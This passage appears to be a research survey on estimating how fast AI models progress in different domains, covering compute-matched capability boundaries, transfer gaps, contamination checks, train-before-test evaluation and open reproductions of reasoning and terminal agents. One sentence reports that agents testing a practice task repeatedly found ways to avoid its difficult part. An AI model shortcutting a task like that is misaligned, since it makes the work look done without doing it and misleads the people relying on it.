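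To see whether the boundaries moved, they divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary in one period and counted how many models exceeded it in the next. If the boundary still covers 98% of models, about 10 out of 500 new models should lie above it. If 40 do, coverage has fallen to 92%, and the boundary has probably risen.

Coverage stayed within two percentage points of the target on GPQA, the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and the reasoning tests BBH and MUSR. The boundary rose in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, instruction following, most clearly between the first two periods. Zhang and colleagues then tested 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still held on most tasks. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the improvement was mostly among models with a lot of pretraining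 compute.

Base models show a similar division between domains. On MMLU-Pro, they scored close to the boundary for post-trained models with the same compute. In mathematics and instruction following, they scored well below it, and post-training produced its largest gains there. This gap reflects more than domain-specific effort, because a base model may have the knowledge to solve a problem but fail to answer in the expected form. Giving every model task-specific training before testing would reduce that disadvantage.

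Compute also seems to affect mainly one general ability. Zhang and colleagues reduced the six benchmarks to three principal components, which together explained about 95% of the variance. Only the boundary for the first component rose clearly with compute, while the other two were almost flat. A model's strength in one domain relative to its general level therefore probably depends more on data and post-training than on pretraining compute.

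### Why a boundary might rise

A rising boundary at fixed pretraining compute suggests targeted work because the comparison holds constant the input that all domains share. Better general methods would probably raise most of the boundaries, so if only two rise, work directed at those two is a plausible reason. This is a difference-in-differences comparison, with the four stable benchmarks as the untreated group.

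Suppose that at 10^24 operations the boundary rises from 40% to 55% in mathematics and from 54% to 56% in general knowledge. The estimated effect of whatever was special to mathematics is then 15 − 2 = 13 points. But developers may have worked just as hard on general knowledge and gained less, in which case the 13 points would reflect the greater ease of mathematics. A stable boundary, like a flat curve of record scores, can mean either that developers put in little effort or that the domain is hard.

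Reinforcement learning could produce this pattern even if developers put equal effort into every domain. It might help most where computers can check the answers, as they can for many mathematics problems and formatting instructions.

Changes in pretraining data are another possible cause. Two models can use the same compute while one is trained on much more mathematics, either because its developer chose to add it or because the web came to contain more worked solutions. Distillation also lets a small model benefit from a larger model's pretraining compute, which the small model's compute figure does not include.

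Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, could also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in AIME 2025, a mathematics contest from February 2025. Models released earlier could not have trained on its questions, so the researchers checked whether later models did better on it than their scores on an older test, MATH-500, would predict:

logit(AIME score) = α + β·logit(MATH-500 score) + γ·(released after the contest)

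A positive γ would suggest contamination. Across 90 models γ was positive, but an estimate that large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.15). The test also provides little evidence about contamination in the hard mathematics problems whose boundary rose. Those problems had been public for years, and if all the models had seen them, comparing earlier and later releases would not reveal it.

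Estimates of progress also depend on whether models are compared at fixed size or fixed compute. Zhang and colleagues also estimated boundaries for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the mathematics boundary rose from 3% to 94%, and the MMLU-Pro boundary rose from 15% to 52%. At fixed compute, however, the MMLU-Pro boundary was roughly stable, probably because developers now train models of a given size on much more text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so training a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion takes 7.5 times the compute. Attributing the whole rise at fixed size to targeted work would therefore exaggerate the effect of that work.

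Among leading commercial models with known compute, GPQA scores rose clearly with compute, but scores on the hard mathematics problems and a mock contest did not. This fits the idea that mathematics depends heavily on something besides pretraining compute. However, there are far fewer of these models, and the best may already be close to the maximum score in mathematics.

Saturation can also make a boundary look stable. On an older version of the leaderboard, the boundaries for school mathematics and a truthfulness test rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third period, every benchmark was saturated. Zhang and colleagues suspect the tests were too old or badly contaminated.

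### The transfer gap as a measure of difficulty

A scaling curve shows how much general training helps, but a developer deciding whether to enter a new domain also needs to know how much domain-specific data it will take. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, estimated both from one formula:

L = (A·p^(−a) + T)·f^(−b) + L₀

In this formula, p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data from the domain, L₀ is the loss that no training can remove, and T is the transfer gap. With unlimited pretraining, the term A·p^(−a) goes to zero and the remaining removable loss is T·f^(−b). A large T means that general training leaves much to learn from domain data. The exponent b measures how quickly the removable loss falls as domain data increases, so it roughly corresponds to λ, the return to effort.

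Barnett took a 2.8-billion-parameter model at 15 stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned these versions on varying amounts of data from five sources, in 750 training runs. The last column below is calculated from the fitted values.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap T | Exponent b | Unremovable loss L₀ | Removable loss left after unlimited pretraining and 1,000 data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
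| Biographies from a fictional universe | 2.57 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.13 | 1.37 | 0.55 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 0.23 | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.76 | 0.11 |

The fictional biographies have the largest gap, as expected, because their facts appear nowhere else. Mathematics papers have the smallest, probably because the pretraining text contained many earlier papers. The model had seen the Enron emails during pretraining but not these mathematics papers, yet the emails have the larger gap. The transfer gap therefore depends on more than whether the exact text was in the training data.

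A domain can have a small gap without being easy, as the cat genome shows. A language model should be poorly prepared for DNA, yet the genome's gap was smaller than the emails' gap. Barnett attributes this to the genome's high unremovable loss. If most of a sequence looks random, a model can quickly learn what little there is to learn. An analyst should therefore consider T together with L₀, and ideally check performance on a task that people care about.

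The pretraining exponent a varied much less across the five sources than b did, so in this experiment general training reduced loss at a similar rate for all five, but the benefit of domain data differed greatly. Doubling the domain data would cut the removable loss by about 15% for the genome, 8% for the biographies and 4% for the mathematics papers.

Barnett suggests that a similar measurement could help estimate the difficulty of robotics, where data is expensive. If the transfer gap from internet text and video to a robot's tasks were small, additional general pretraining might be enough. If it were large, a developer would have to pay for demonstrations. The experiment used less than a millionth of the compute that trained Meta's Llama 3 70B, but it covered only one model size and mostly text. Barnett thinks the gap may shrink as models grow. In that case, a domain that looks difficult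 when measured with a small model could become easier without any work directed at it.

### When performance does not follow the curve

Most of these measurements use loss, but "progress in a domain" usually means success at its tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether performance improved predictably as models got better at predicting text. Only 18 (39%) had a clean trend. On the others, results were noisy, moved up and down, got worse, showed no trend or stayed flat before jumping.

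Models may have improved on the other 61% as well. Performance on a task may improve greatly in a sudden jump that a curve fitted to earlier results could not predict. The finding is still a serious problem for comparing domains. Keeping only tasks with clean curves biases the sample, and fitting a straight line to every task produces some meaningless slopes.

Small changes in method can alter the result. Lourie and colleagues compared two bodies of training text on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Which one looked better depended on whether they measured general progress on web text or on computer code. On a test of common sense, one research group's models gave an irregular curve and another's gave a clean one, perhaps because the groups used different numbers of answer choices.

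Better testing can remove some of this irregularity. Held and colleagues tried several ways of presenting MMLU questions. Compute explained only 28% of the variance in loss when models had to choose a letter, but 61% when the researchers calculated the probability of each letter together with the full text of its answer. The highest accuracy was almost the same with both methods.

Even a clean curve can have a slope that depends on the scoring. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested one family of models on school mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. They fitted

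−log(share solved) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

where C is pretraining compute. As they allowed more attempts, α rose from about 0.12 to 0.375. Ten times the compute reduced the second term by 24% at the lower exponent and 58% at the higher one. The models and problems were the same. If a coding benchmark allowed many attempts and a law benchmark allowed one, coding could look much more responsive to compute for this reason alone.

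### Untargeted models and the frontier

No base model is completely untargeted, because somebody chose its training text. Dolma includes code and mathematics. Building DCLM Baseline required deciding which web pages were good enough to keep, and building Nemotron-CC required deciding which pages to rephrase. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which choosing pretraining data to match particular tasks substantially improved performance on them. A developer can therefore favour a domain before post-training begins.

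Such a preference persists when the mixture is fixed, because every domain's data grows by the same factor and the amounts remain unequal. If 10% of the text is code, a model trained on ten times as much text is also trained on ten times as much code. The coding curve therefore includes the effects of both more code and more general training.

A shared recipe may also suit some domains better than others. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) cites an earlier study which found that code needs more training data per parameter than ordinary language. Researchers who balance model size and data for general text may therefore underestimate what the same compute could achieve in code.

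Training models on several documented text collections, as Held and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. If a domain's slope is shallow with every collection, one developer's choices are less likely to be the reason. But all three of their collections may contain little Nigerian English, so a shallow slope with all three could still result from a shortage of data.

The small scale of these experiments is a further problem. *Predictable Scale* (2025) notes that leading models often use more than 10^25 operations and that findings from low-compute experiments frequently fail to hold at that scale. The largest budget in Held and colleagues' main comparison was 10^20 operations, 100,000 times smaller. If the Nemotron-CC exponents held beyond that range, humanities loss would equal science loss at about 2×10^20 operations and be about 41% lower by 10^25. Nothing in the data supports such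 a reversal, and it seems much more likely that performance in the two domains would converge and then stay roughly equal.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far such forecasts can extrapolate. They used models trained with less compute to predict the success rate of the highest-compute model in the same family, which used about 2×10^22 training operations. The forecasts were reliable only when the lower-compute models came within a factor of about 100 of that model's compute. If the same limit applied at 10^25 operations, researchers would need models trained with at least 10^23, a thousand times the most compute used for any model in the regional English comparison.

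Combining models from different developers would extend the range but would no longer hold the training recipe fixed. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that model families vary in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute often scored lower than those trained with less. A steeper slope across families might therefore mean only that the larger models came from better developers.

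Some relationships do seem to hold over a wider range. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, the relationship between the probability a model assigned to correct reference solutions and its success rate was stable across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Held and colleagues found that the relationship between loss and MMLU accuracy in their own models also held in several larger open models. A laboratory could record a frontier model's loss on many domains at intermediate stages of pretraining to get slopes at the relevant scale without training a separate family of models.

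## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Two models with the same knowledge can score differently on a test because their developers gave them different amounts of practice with that kind of test. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on how much their training data overlap with the tests.

Train-before-test avoids the need to measure how much earlier practice each model has had on a task. An analyst collects examples of the task that are not in the test, fine-tunes every model on those same examples (a short extra round of training), and then runs the test. With enough examples, earlier differences in practice should stop mattering. Any remaining lead should come from the model's size and general training, not from how much its developer had trained it on that task.

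### Task contamination

Practising a task is different from seeing the test questions in advance. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) use the title term to mean that pretraining data contain training examples of a task. They tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets, and checked whether each model did better on each dataset than always guessing the most common answer. Models did so much more often on datasets released before their training data were collected than on later ones.

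Rising difficulty in the later datasets probably does not explain the result. Li and Flanigan looked at a language model's accuracy on each dataset after fine-tuning on it, and found no relation to the dataset's year of release (R² = 0.001). They had also removed some tasks that were known to be hard for large models. A change within the GPT-3 series also suggests that difficulty is not the cause. Between two successive versions, average scores rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on newer ones, whereas a general improvement should have raised both.

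### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, corrected for differences in preparation by giving every model the same training. They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, split into those from before November 2023 and those from after. Around then, developers began to report adding instruction examples to pretraining, rewriting text as questions and answers, or choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. These methods give a model practice for the test, though they aren't cheating.

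They fitted

A = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + δ·N + ε

where A is accuracy, r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point on the compute scale at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so δ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, and 19.1 on GSM8K, the test of school mathematics.

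The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained far more than the newer ones. Afterwards, δ was about half a point in size on both tests and not statistically different from zero.

The MMLU result hardly changed when the researchers tuned the learning rate for the newer models only, so it probably wasn't caused by training settings that happened to suit older models. The researchers also created a similar lead artificially by fine-tuning a copy of each of the larger older models, which raised accuracy by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they then trained both the copies and the originals further, the difference fell to 0.6 points. This is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers knew exactly which models had received the extra fine-tuning.

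Much of the practice for the knowledge tests seems to have taught models the format. On ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, a model's answer is normally the option text to which it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead on either test when scored this way. When the researchers listed four lettered options instead, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points respectively. Removing the letters from MMLU reduced the newer models' lead to 0.8 points, so they did not necessarily know more than the older ones.

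*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also found that skill with a format develops separately from knowledge. A model became competent at completing statements after 70,000 training steps and at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but at negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000.

Training all the models equally before the test reduced the estimate of progress since November 2023 to about a sixth of its original size. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors drew one curve through the older models' best scores at each level of compute and another through the best scores of all models, and measured progress as the area between the two. However, the newest model in the study dates from June 2024, before reasoning models became common.

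### Practice and the point of emergence

Emergence is the pattern in which models do no better than guessing up to some scale and then improve quickly. It matters for domain rates because a domain where models are still below that scale seems to be making no progress.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, showed that a little practice moves this point. They took versions of the OpenLLaMA models saved during pretraining and fitted

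performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as the model improves, and B is the performance of models that have not yet passed the point of emergence. E is the loss at which performance starts to rise. Fine-tuning raised E, so weaker models began to succeed, and more examples raised it further. They described the shift as

E = k·log(D)^a + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are constants. By extrapolating down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they could predict when models without fine-tuning would start to succeed. In some cases the prediction worked with models that had only a quarter of the necessary compute. A domain with a flat curve may therefore be close to a jump, and fine-tuning can reveal this before ordinary scores do.

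Dominguez-Olmedo's team measured the same shift in terms of compute.

| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which MMLU scores start to rise | Compute at which GSM8K scores start to rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3×10^22 | 2.2×10^22 |
| 16,000 | 1.1×10^21 | 9.1×10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6×10^20 | 4.2×10^21 |
| 320,000 | – | 1.3×10^21 |

With 64,000 examples, the threshold fell by a factor of 23 on MMLU but only 5 on GSM8K. The examples averaged roughly 300 tokens in both datasets, so the amount of training was similar. This is close to a direct comparison of how much the same effort helps in two domains, and school mathematics looks harder. However, the models may have started with different amounts of exposure to the two tasks.

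Fine-tuning also made scores easier to predict from compute. For the older models, a straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variance in MMLU scores before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 examples.

### Whether benchmarks agree after equal training

If uneven practice distorts scores, giving models equal training should also make different benchmarks rank them more consistently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in six categories, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

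They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

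The first principal component, which reflects general capability, explained 70% of the variance in scores before the training and 86% after. Much of the apparent specialisation therefore came from uneven practice. This is some evidence against Epoch AI's "contingent" world of separate abilities. But the first component also rises with pretraining compute, so spending common to all domains could still explain part of that component.

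Consistent rankings do not imply equal rates of progress. If each new model gains 10 points in one domain and 1 point in another, the models will rank the same in both domains, even though progress is ten times as fast in the first. The choice of benchmarks also limits what the study can show about difficulty. The researchers dropped six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. An analyst of intrinsic difficulty would most want to keep the tasks on which practice does not help.

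### Reinforcement learning in place of labelled examples

For reasoning tasks, fine-tuning on worked solutions can distort the comparison. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. A correction meant to remove the effect of developers' data choices would therefore add the effect of the analyst's own choice of dataset. Some tests, such as the AIME mathematics contest, have no official training set.

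In March 2026 they proposed a method that needs only one labelled example. The model first practises on that example through reinforcement learning, which teaches it the form of the task. It then trains on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. It attempts each question 32 times and is rewarded for the attempts that give the most common answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 14 of its 32 attempts and no wrong answer more than 6 times. The training will push it towards the right answer because that is its most common one. If its most common answer were wrong, the training would push it towards that instead. The method therefore mostly makes a model give its most common answer more often.

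The single labelled example can be essential. On a test of clinical diagnosis, a small general model trained without it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Training on the test questions can also cause overfitting, so Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

In published scores, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning beat the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same preparation, this lead almost disappeared. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's solutions and kept a consistent advantage. The experiment limited answers to 3,072 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at greater length.

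Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artefacts of task familiarity. But their correction is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the result does not show that the developers' training achieved nothing. It could also mean that a small amount of such training produces most of the gain. In that case, mathematics responds well to initial effort, and much of the teams' later effort had little effect.

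Unfamiliarity can hide ability in neglected domains too. On the clinical test, Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3% after the training, and MedGemma-3-4B rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors, although they received all the patient's information at once and did not have to decide what to ask for. An analyst who saw only the scores from before the training could easily have blamed them on the difficulty of medicine.

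### Applying the method to rates of progress

To apply train-before-test to rates, an analyst would take models released over several years and calculate each domain's trend twice, once from ordinary scores and once from scores after every model has received the same training. The difference between the two trends estimates how much of the progress came from models' growing familiarity with the tasks.

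The following example is invented.

| Domain and test | Score of 2024 model | Score of 2026 model | Gain in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, ordinary test | 30% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Mathematics, after equal training | 60% | 75% | 0.35 |
| Reading contracts, ordinary test | 30% | 45% | 0.32 |
| Reading contracts, after equal training | 50% | 64% | 0.29 |

Mathematics progresses 2.6 times as fast as reading contracts on the ordinary test, but only 1.2 times as fast after equal training. Familiarity adds 0.50 to the yearly gain in mathematics and about 0.04 to the gain in contracts, which accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the gap between the two rates. A developer could expect a modest amount of practice to improve contract reading quickly, since it raises the 2026 model's score from 45% to 64%. If mathematics had still progressed 2.6 times as fast after equal training, more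 practice of this kind would not close the gap.

The calculation assumes that the extra training makes earlier practice irrelevant in both domains. A number of examples that achieves this in one domain may be far too small in another, so the analyst should keep adding examples until even the best-prepared models stop improving.

None of these studies calculates a rate of progress for each domain before and after equal training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues came closest when they repeated their comparison on five more benchmarks, using the models they had already fine-tuned.

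| Benchmark | What it tests | Newer models' lead before equal training, in points | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 19.1 | under 1 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 7.3 | under 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic knowledge | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 1.5 | under 1 |
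| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.4 | under 1 |

After equal training, developers appear to have improved what they get from the same compute equally in school mathematics and academic knowledge. From the ordinary scores, an analyst would conclude that they had improved much more in school mathematics. On hard mathematics, the newer models keep most of their small lead after equal training, which fits the rise in the capability boundary for mathematics.

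The remaining leads may partly reflect unsuitable practice material. Most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, while those in MMLU-Pro have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, equal training reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. The hard mathematics problems also contain much more formula notation than the practice problems. All seven benchmarks consist of written questions, so they cannot show whether familiarity explains the gaps between coding, computer use and driving.

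### Closed models and deep preparation

Extending the method to those domains would be difficult because the analyst must train the models, which some commercial providers do not easily allow. Most of the best-known trends, including METR's time horizons, depend on closed models. An analyst could study open-weight models instead, but their developers may have different priorities from those of closed-model developers.

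Another obstacle is that many newer benchmarks come without training data, and demonstrations of driving or computer use are expensive to collect. The reinforcement-learning version needs less data but does not suit code generation, because the most common program among 32 attempts may be wrong. Wang and Heckel have not yet tested it on agents. The extra running time matters less for small models. On one with 0.6 billion parameters, their method took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, and supervised fine-tuning took about 32 times as long.

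A more basic limit is that a short round of training can equalise only shallow practice, whereas developers can also prepare a model for a domain throughout pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top tenth. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions cannot give a rival model the facts and methods in such a collection. In O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment, knowledge missing from pretraining was similarly hard to add later.

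The effects of this deeper preparation remain in the trend after equal training, so an analyst could mistake them for evidence of low intrinsic difficulty. The part that equal training removes does not reflect developer effort alone either, because familiarity can also come from a growing supply of data.

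## Open reproductions as experiments with known effort

Analysts can rarely retrain a closed model, but they can study open reproductions, which are public attempts to match one of its capabilities. The team usually publishes its data, training method and computing time, so an analyst can estimate E, the effort in r = θ·E^λ. If reproductions in several domains used similar budgets, their results would show where the same effort produces more progress. The main weakness is that nearly every team starts from a model someone else trained, and the effort that went into that model is much harder to measure.

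### Fixed scores and fixed budgets

Open reproductions offer two measures of how much effort improves results in a domain. The first is the effort needed to reach a fixed score, such as that of a particular closed model. The second is the gain from the same amount of effort in each domain.

The two can give very different impressions of the same gap. Suppose that the gain g from a project follows the same kind of formula, g = θ·E^λ. The cost of a fixed gain is then

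E = (g / θ)^(1/λ)

A modest difference in ease can produce a large ratio of costs. If domain A is twice as easy as domain B and λ is 0.5, the same budget produces twice the gain in A, and the same gain costs a quarter as much there. If λ is 0.25, the same gain costs a sixteenth as much in A.

A team can also estimate λ directly by varying its own budget within one domain. If 1,000 examples raise a score by 6 points and 4,000 raise it by 12, λ is 0.5. Reverse causality can distort regressions on papers or spending, but it does not distort this estimate, because the team chose the amounts before it knew the results.

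### Mathematics and terminal work

One of the best-known reproductions is DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model. Luo, Tan and colleagues built it after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's o1 whose exact training recipe remained private. They found that repeating DeepSeek's training directly would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 chips, even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They needed 3,800 hours because they started from a distilled model and raised the limit on answer length in stages. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) report that DeepScaleR's training data contains about 40,000 problems.

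DeepScaleR scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems, compared with 40.0% for OpenAI's o1-preview. An independent rerun, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview Reproduce*, scored 40.4%. The rerun's score is less than one problem below the original's, so the recipe seems to work for other people too.

The size of the gain is less certain because it depends on how one tests the starting model. That model scored 28.8% in the published comparison, but the model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, reports 22.9% at the start of training, probably because the first stage cut long answers short. DeepScaleR therefore gained either 14 or 20 points.

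*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* describes a later, much cheaper run on the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. It used 7,000 examples and four A40 chips for at most a day, and cost $42. That is about a fortieth of DeepScaleR's chip hours, on a slower chip. The new model scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, or 14 problems out of 30. If it had only one attempt at each problem, luck could easily have moved the score by several points, but the cost of matching o1-preview on this contest had clearly fallen a lot. It fell because later teams knew more about which training would work, not because the mathematics had become easier.

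A second domain is terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build 1,535 practice tasks and had a strong open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempt each task twice. They kept 2,852 trajectories (step-by-step records of these attempts) and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on them. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of terminal work, rose from 46.8% to 60.7%.

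They also list how much training data earlier open agents used. A selection of these shows that the number of examples is a poor measure of effort.

| Agent | Starting model | Training trajectories | Score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | Qwen3-32B | 490,500 | 27.4% |
| Meta-Task-32B | Qwen3-32B | 3,200 | 31.8% |
| CLI-Universe-32B | Qwen3-32B | 6,000 | 33.4% |
| Starting model alone | Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 41.6% |
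| RST-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | 327,200 | 49.4% |
| Terminal-Universe-27B | Qwen3.5-27B | 32,000 | 52.8% |
| TerminalHorizon-27B (Zou and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-27B | 2,852 | 55.8% |

Among the agents built on Qwen3-32B, the one with by far the most data scored lowest, partly because trajectories differ in length. Zou and colleagues' trajectories average 52.8 turns, while tasks from RST's collection took about 10.8 turns when the team tested them with the same teacher. RST-27B used 115 times as many trajectories as Zou and colleagues, but perhaps 23 times as many turns.

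The starting model made a larger difference than any of the datasets. Without extra training, Qwen3.5-27B did better than every agent in the table that started from Qwen3-32B. An analyst who compared the CLI-Universe and TerminalHorizon projects by their budgets would credit a few thousand trajectories with an improvement that came mostly from Qwen's developers.

The number of trajectories also does not measure the work of making good tasks. One task, restoring a messaging service after a network failure, was rebuilt five times because the agents testing it kept finding ways to avoid the difficult part. A laboratory that copied the finished dataset would not have to repeat any of this work.

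Zou and colleagues checked whether their practice tasks contained test questions. They compared all 1,535 tasks with 3,251 items from 12 benchmarks and found no shared run of 13 words. An AI model then checked the full text of the 190 most similar pairs and flagged none as copies. The audit is careful, but it does not cover the pretraining data of Qwen3.5 or the teacher.

Terminal practice also improved other skills. On AutomationBench, a test of office automation, the share of tasks completed rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. This is a gain of 1.27 in log-odds, more than twice the 0.56 gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The spillover may have been fairly direct, because the practice tasks covered 25 professional fields, including payroll.

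### Three thousand examples in each of six domains

Separate projects differ in too many ways for a clean comparison of domains. Cheng and colleagues came closer by training the same two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on 3,000 examples from each of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. They used reinforcement learning, first on one domain at a time and then on all 18,000 examples together, and tested every resulting model in every domain.

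Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised in a different domain. They improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless they practised on those directly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the base models had seen so much mathematics, code and science in pretraining that almost any practice helped them use it. If so, quick gains in mathematics partly reflect earlier exposure, and a developer who wants better logic or table reading will have to provide practice in those domains.

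Besides exposure, easier test problems may help explain why the familiar domains improved readily. Data from other domains improved scores on the easier mathematics and programming tests, but improved them considerably less on two harder tests, AIME 2024 for mathematics and LiveCodeBench for programming.

Two kinds of logic puzzle allow a closer comparison. In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. In ARC-AGI, the solver finds the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Before filtering, the full training collection contained about 5,700 zebra puzzles and 4,800 puzzles of the ARC type. After training on the full collection, the smaller model scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, with some credit for partly correct answers, but only 3.3% on ARC-AGI. Three other open models trained from the same base model, mostly on mathematics or science, scored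 at most 1% on both. For this base model, a lack of practice explains much of the weakness on zebra puzzles, while ARC-AGI scores improved far less with a similar amount of practice.

The training also had different effects in different domains. When the smaller base model was given 64 attempts at each AIME problem, it caught up with the trained version, so training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On zebra puzzles, however, the trained models solved problems that the base models did not solve even with many attempts.

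Effort differed between domains even though each had the same number of examples. The team discarded examples that were too easy, probably wrong or unlikely to teach the model much. This removed 54% of the remaining mathematics problems and 89% of the science questions, for which the team set a stricter standard because answers were harder to check. At those rates, 3,000 finished examples require about 6,500 candidates in mathematics and 26,000 in science. Computing time also differed, both because each run continued until scores stopped rising and because answers grew longer in some domains but shorter in others.

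The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Training on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixed set raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered the HumanEval programming score from 82.3% to 73.1%. Choosing different problems could therefore make mathematics look more or less responsive to effort.

The team's full training runs combined programming with other domains. Each run took about three days on 160 chips, or roughly 11,500 chip hours, and used 92,000 examples, of which 18,100 were programming problems. The smaller model scored 16.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 5.5% to 8.5% for the other three open models. As with shared pretraining, there is no sound way to assign a share of the chip hours to programming.

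### Where chess training levelled off

Chess moves are easy to grade, but in early attempts, language models trained on chess with reinforcement learning soon stopped improving. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. One version of the training rewarded only the best move. The other used a separate chess network to score each move by the chance of winning after it, so a fairly good move earned a partial reward. The second version usually worked better, but every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles. A chess model rated 1800, about the level of a strong club player, solves 66.5%.

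The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning written by OpenAI's o3. The models' explanations became more thorough, but further reinforcement learning reached a similar plateau, and Llama's score fell. The models seemed to lack a basic understanding of chess. None of the models could give the correct position after a short sequence of moves. When choosing the better of two moves, even the instruction-tuned versions were right only 52% to 54% of the time, little better than guessing. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little chess in pretraining.

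Other results in the same paper support this suspicion and make intrinsic difficulty a less likely explanation. The network that scored the moves has less than a tenth as many parameters as the smallest language model in the study, but it solves 95.4% of puzzles after training on 15 billion moves rated by Stockfish. The researchers also cite a language model that reached a rating of 1788 after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of chess games. Neural networks can learn chess well when trained on enough chess data, and the plateau shows that a small amount of reinforcement learning could not replace that data.

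Whether training has levelled off also depends on what researchers measure. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports the same plateau in move quality, but reinforcement learning still reduced illegal moves and stopped the model from claiming false checkmates.

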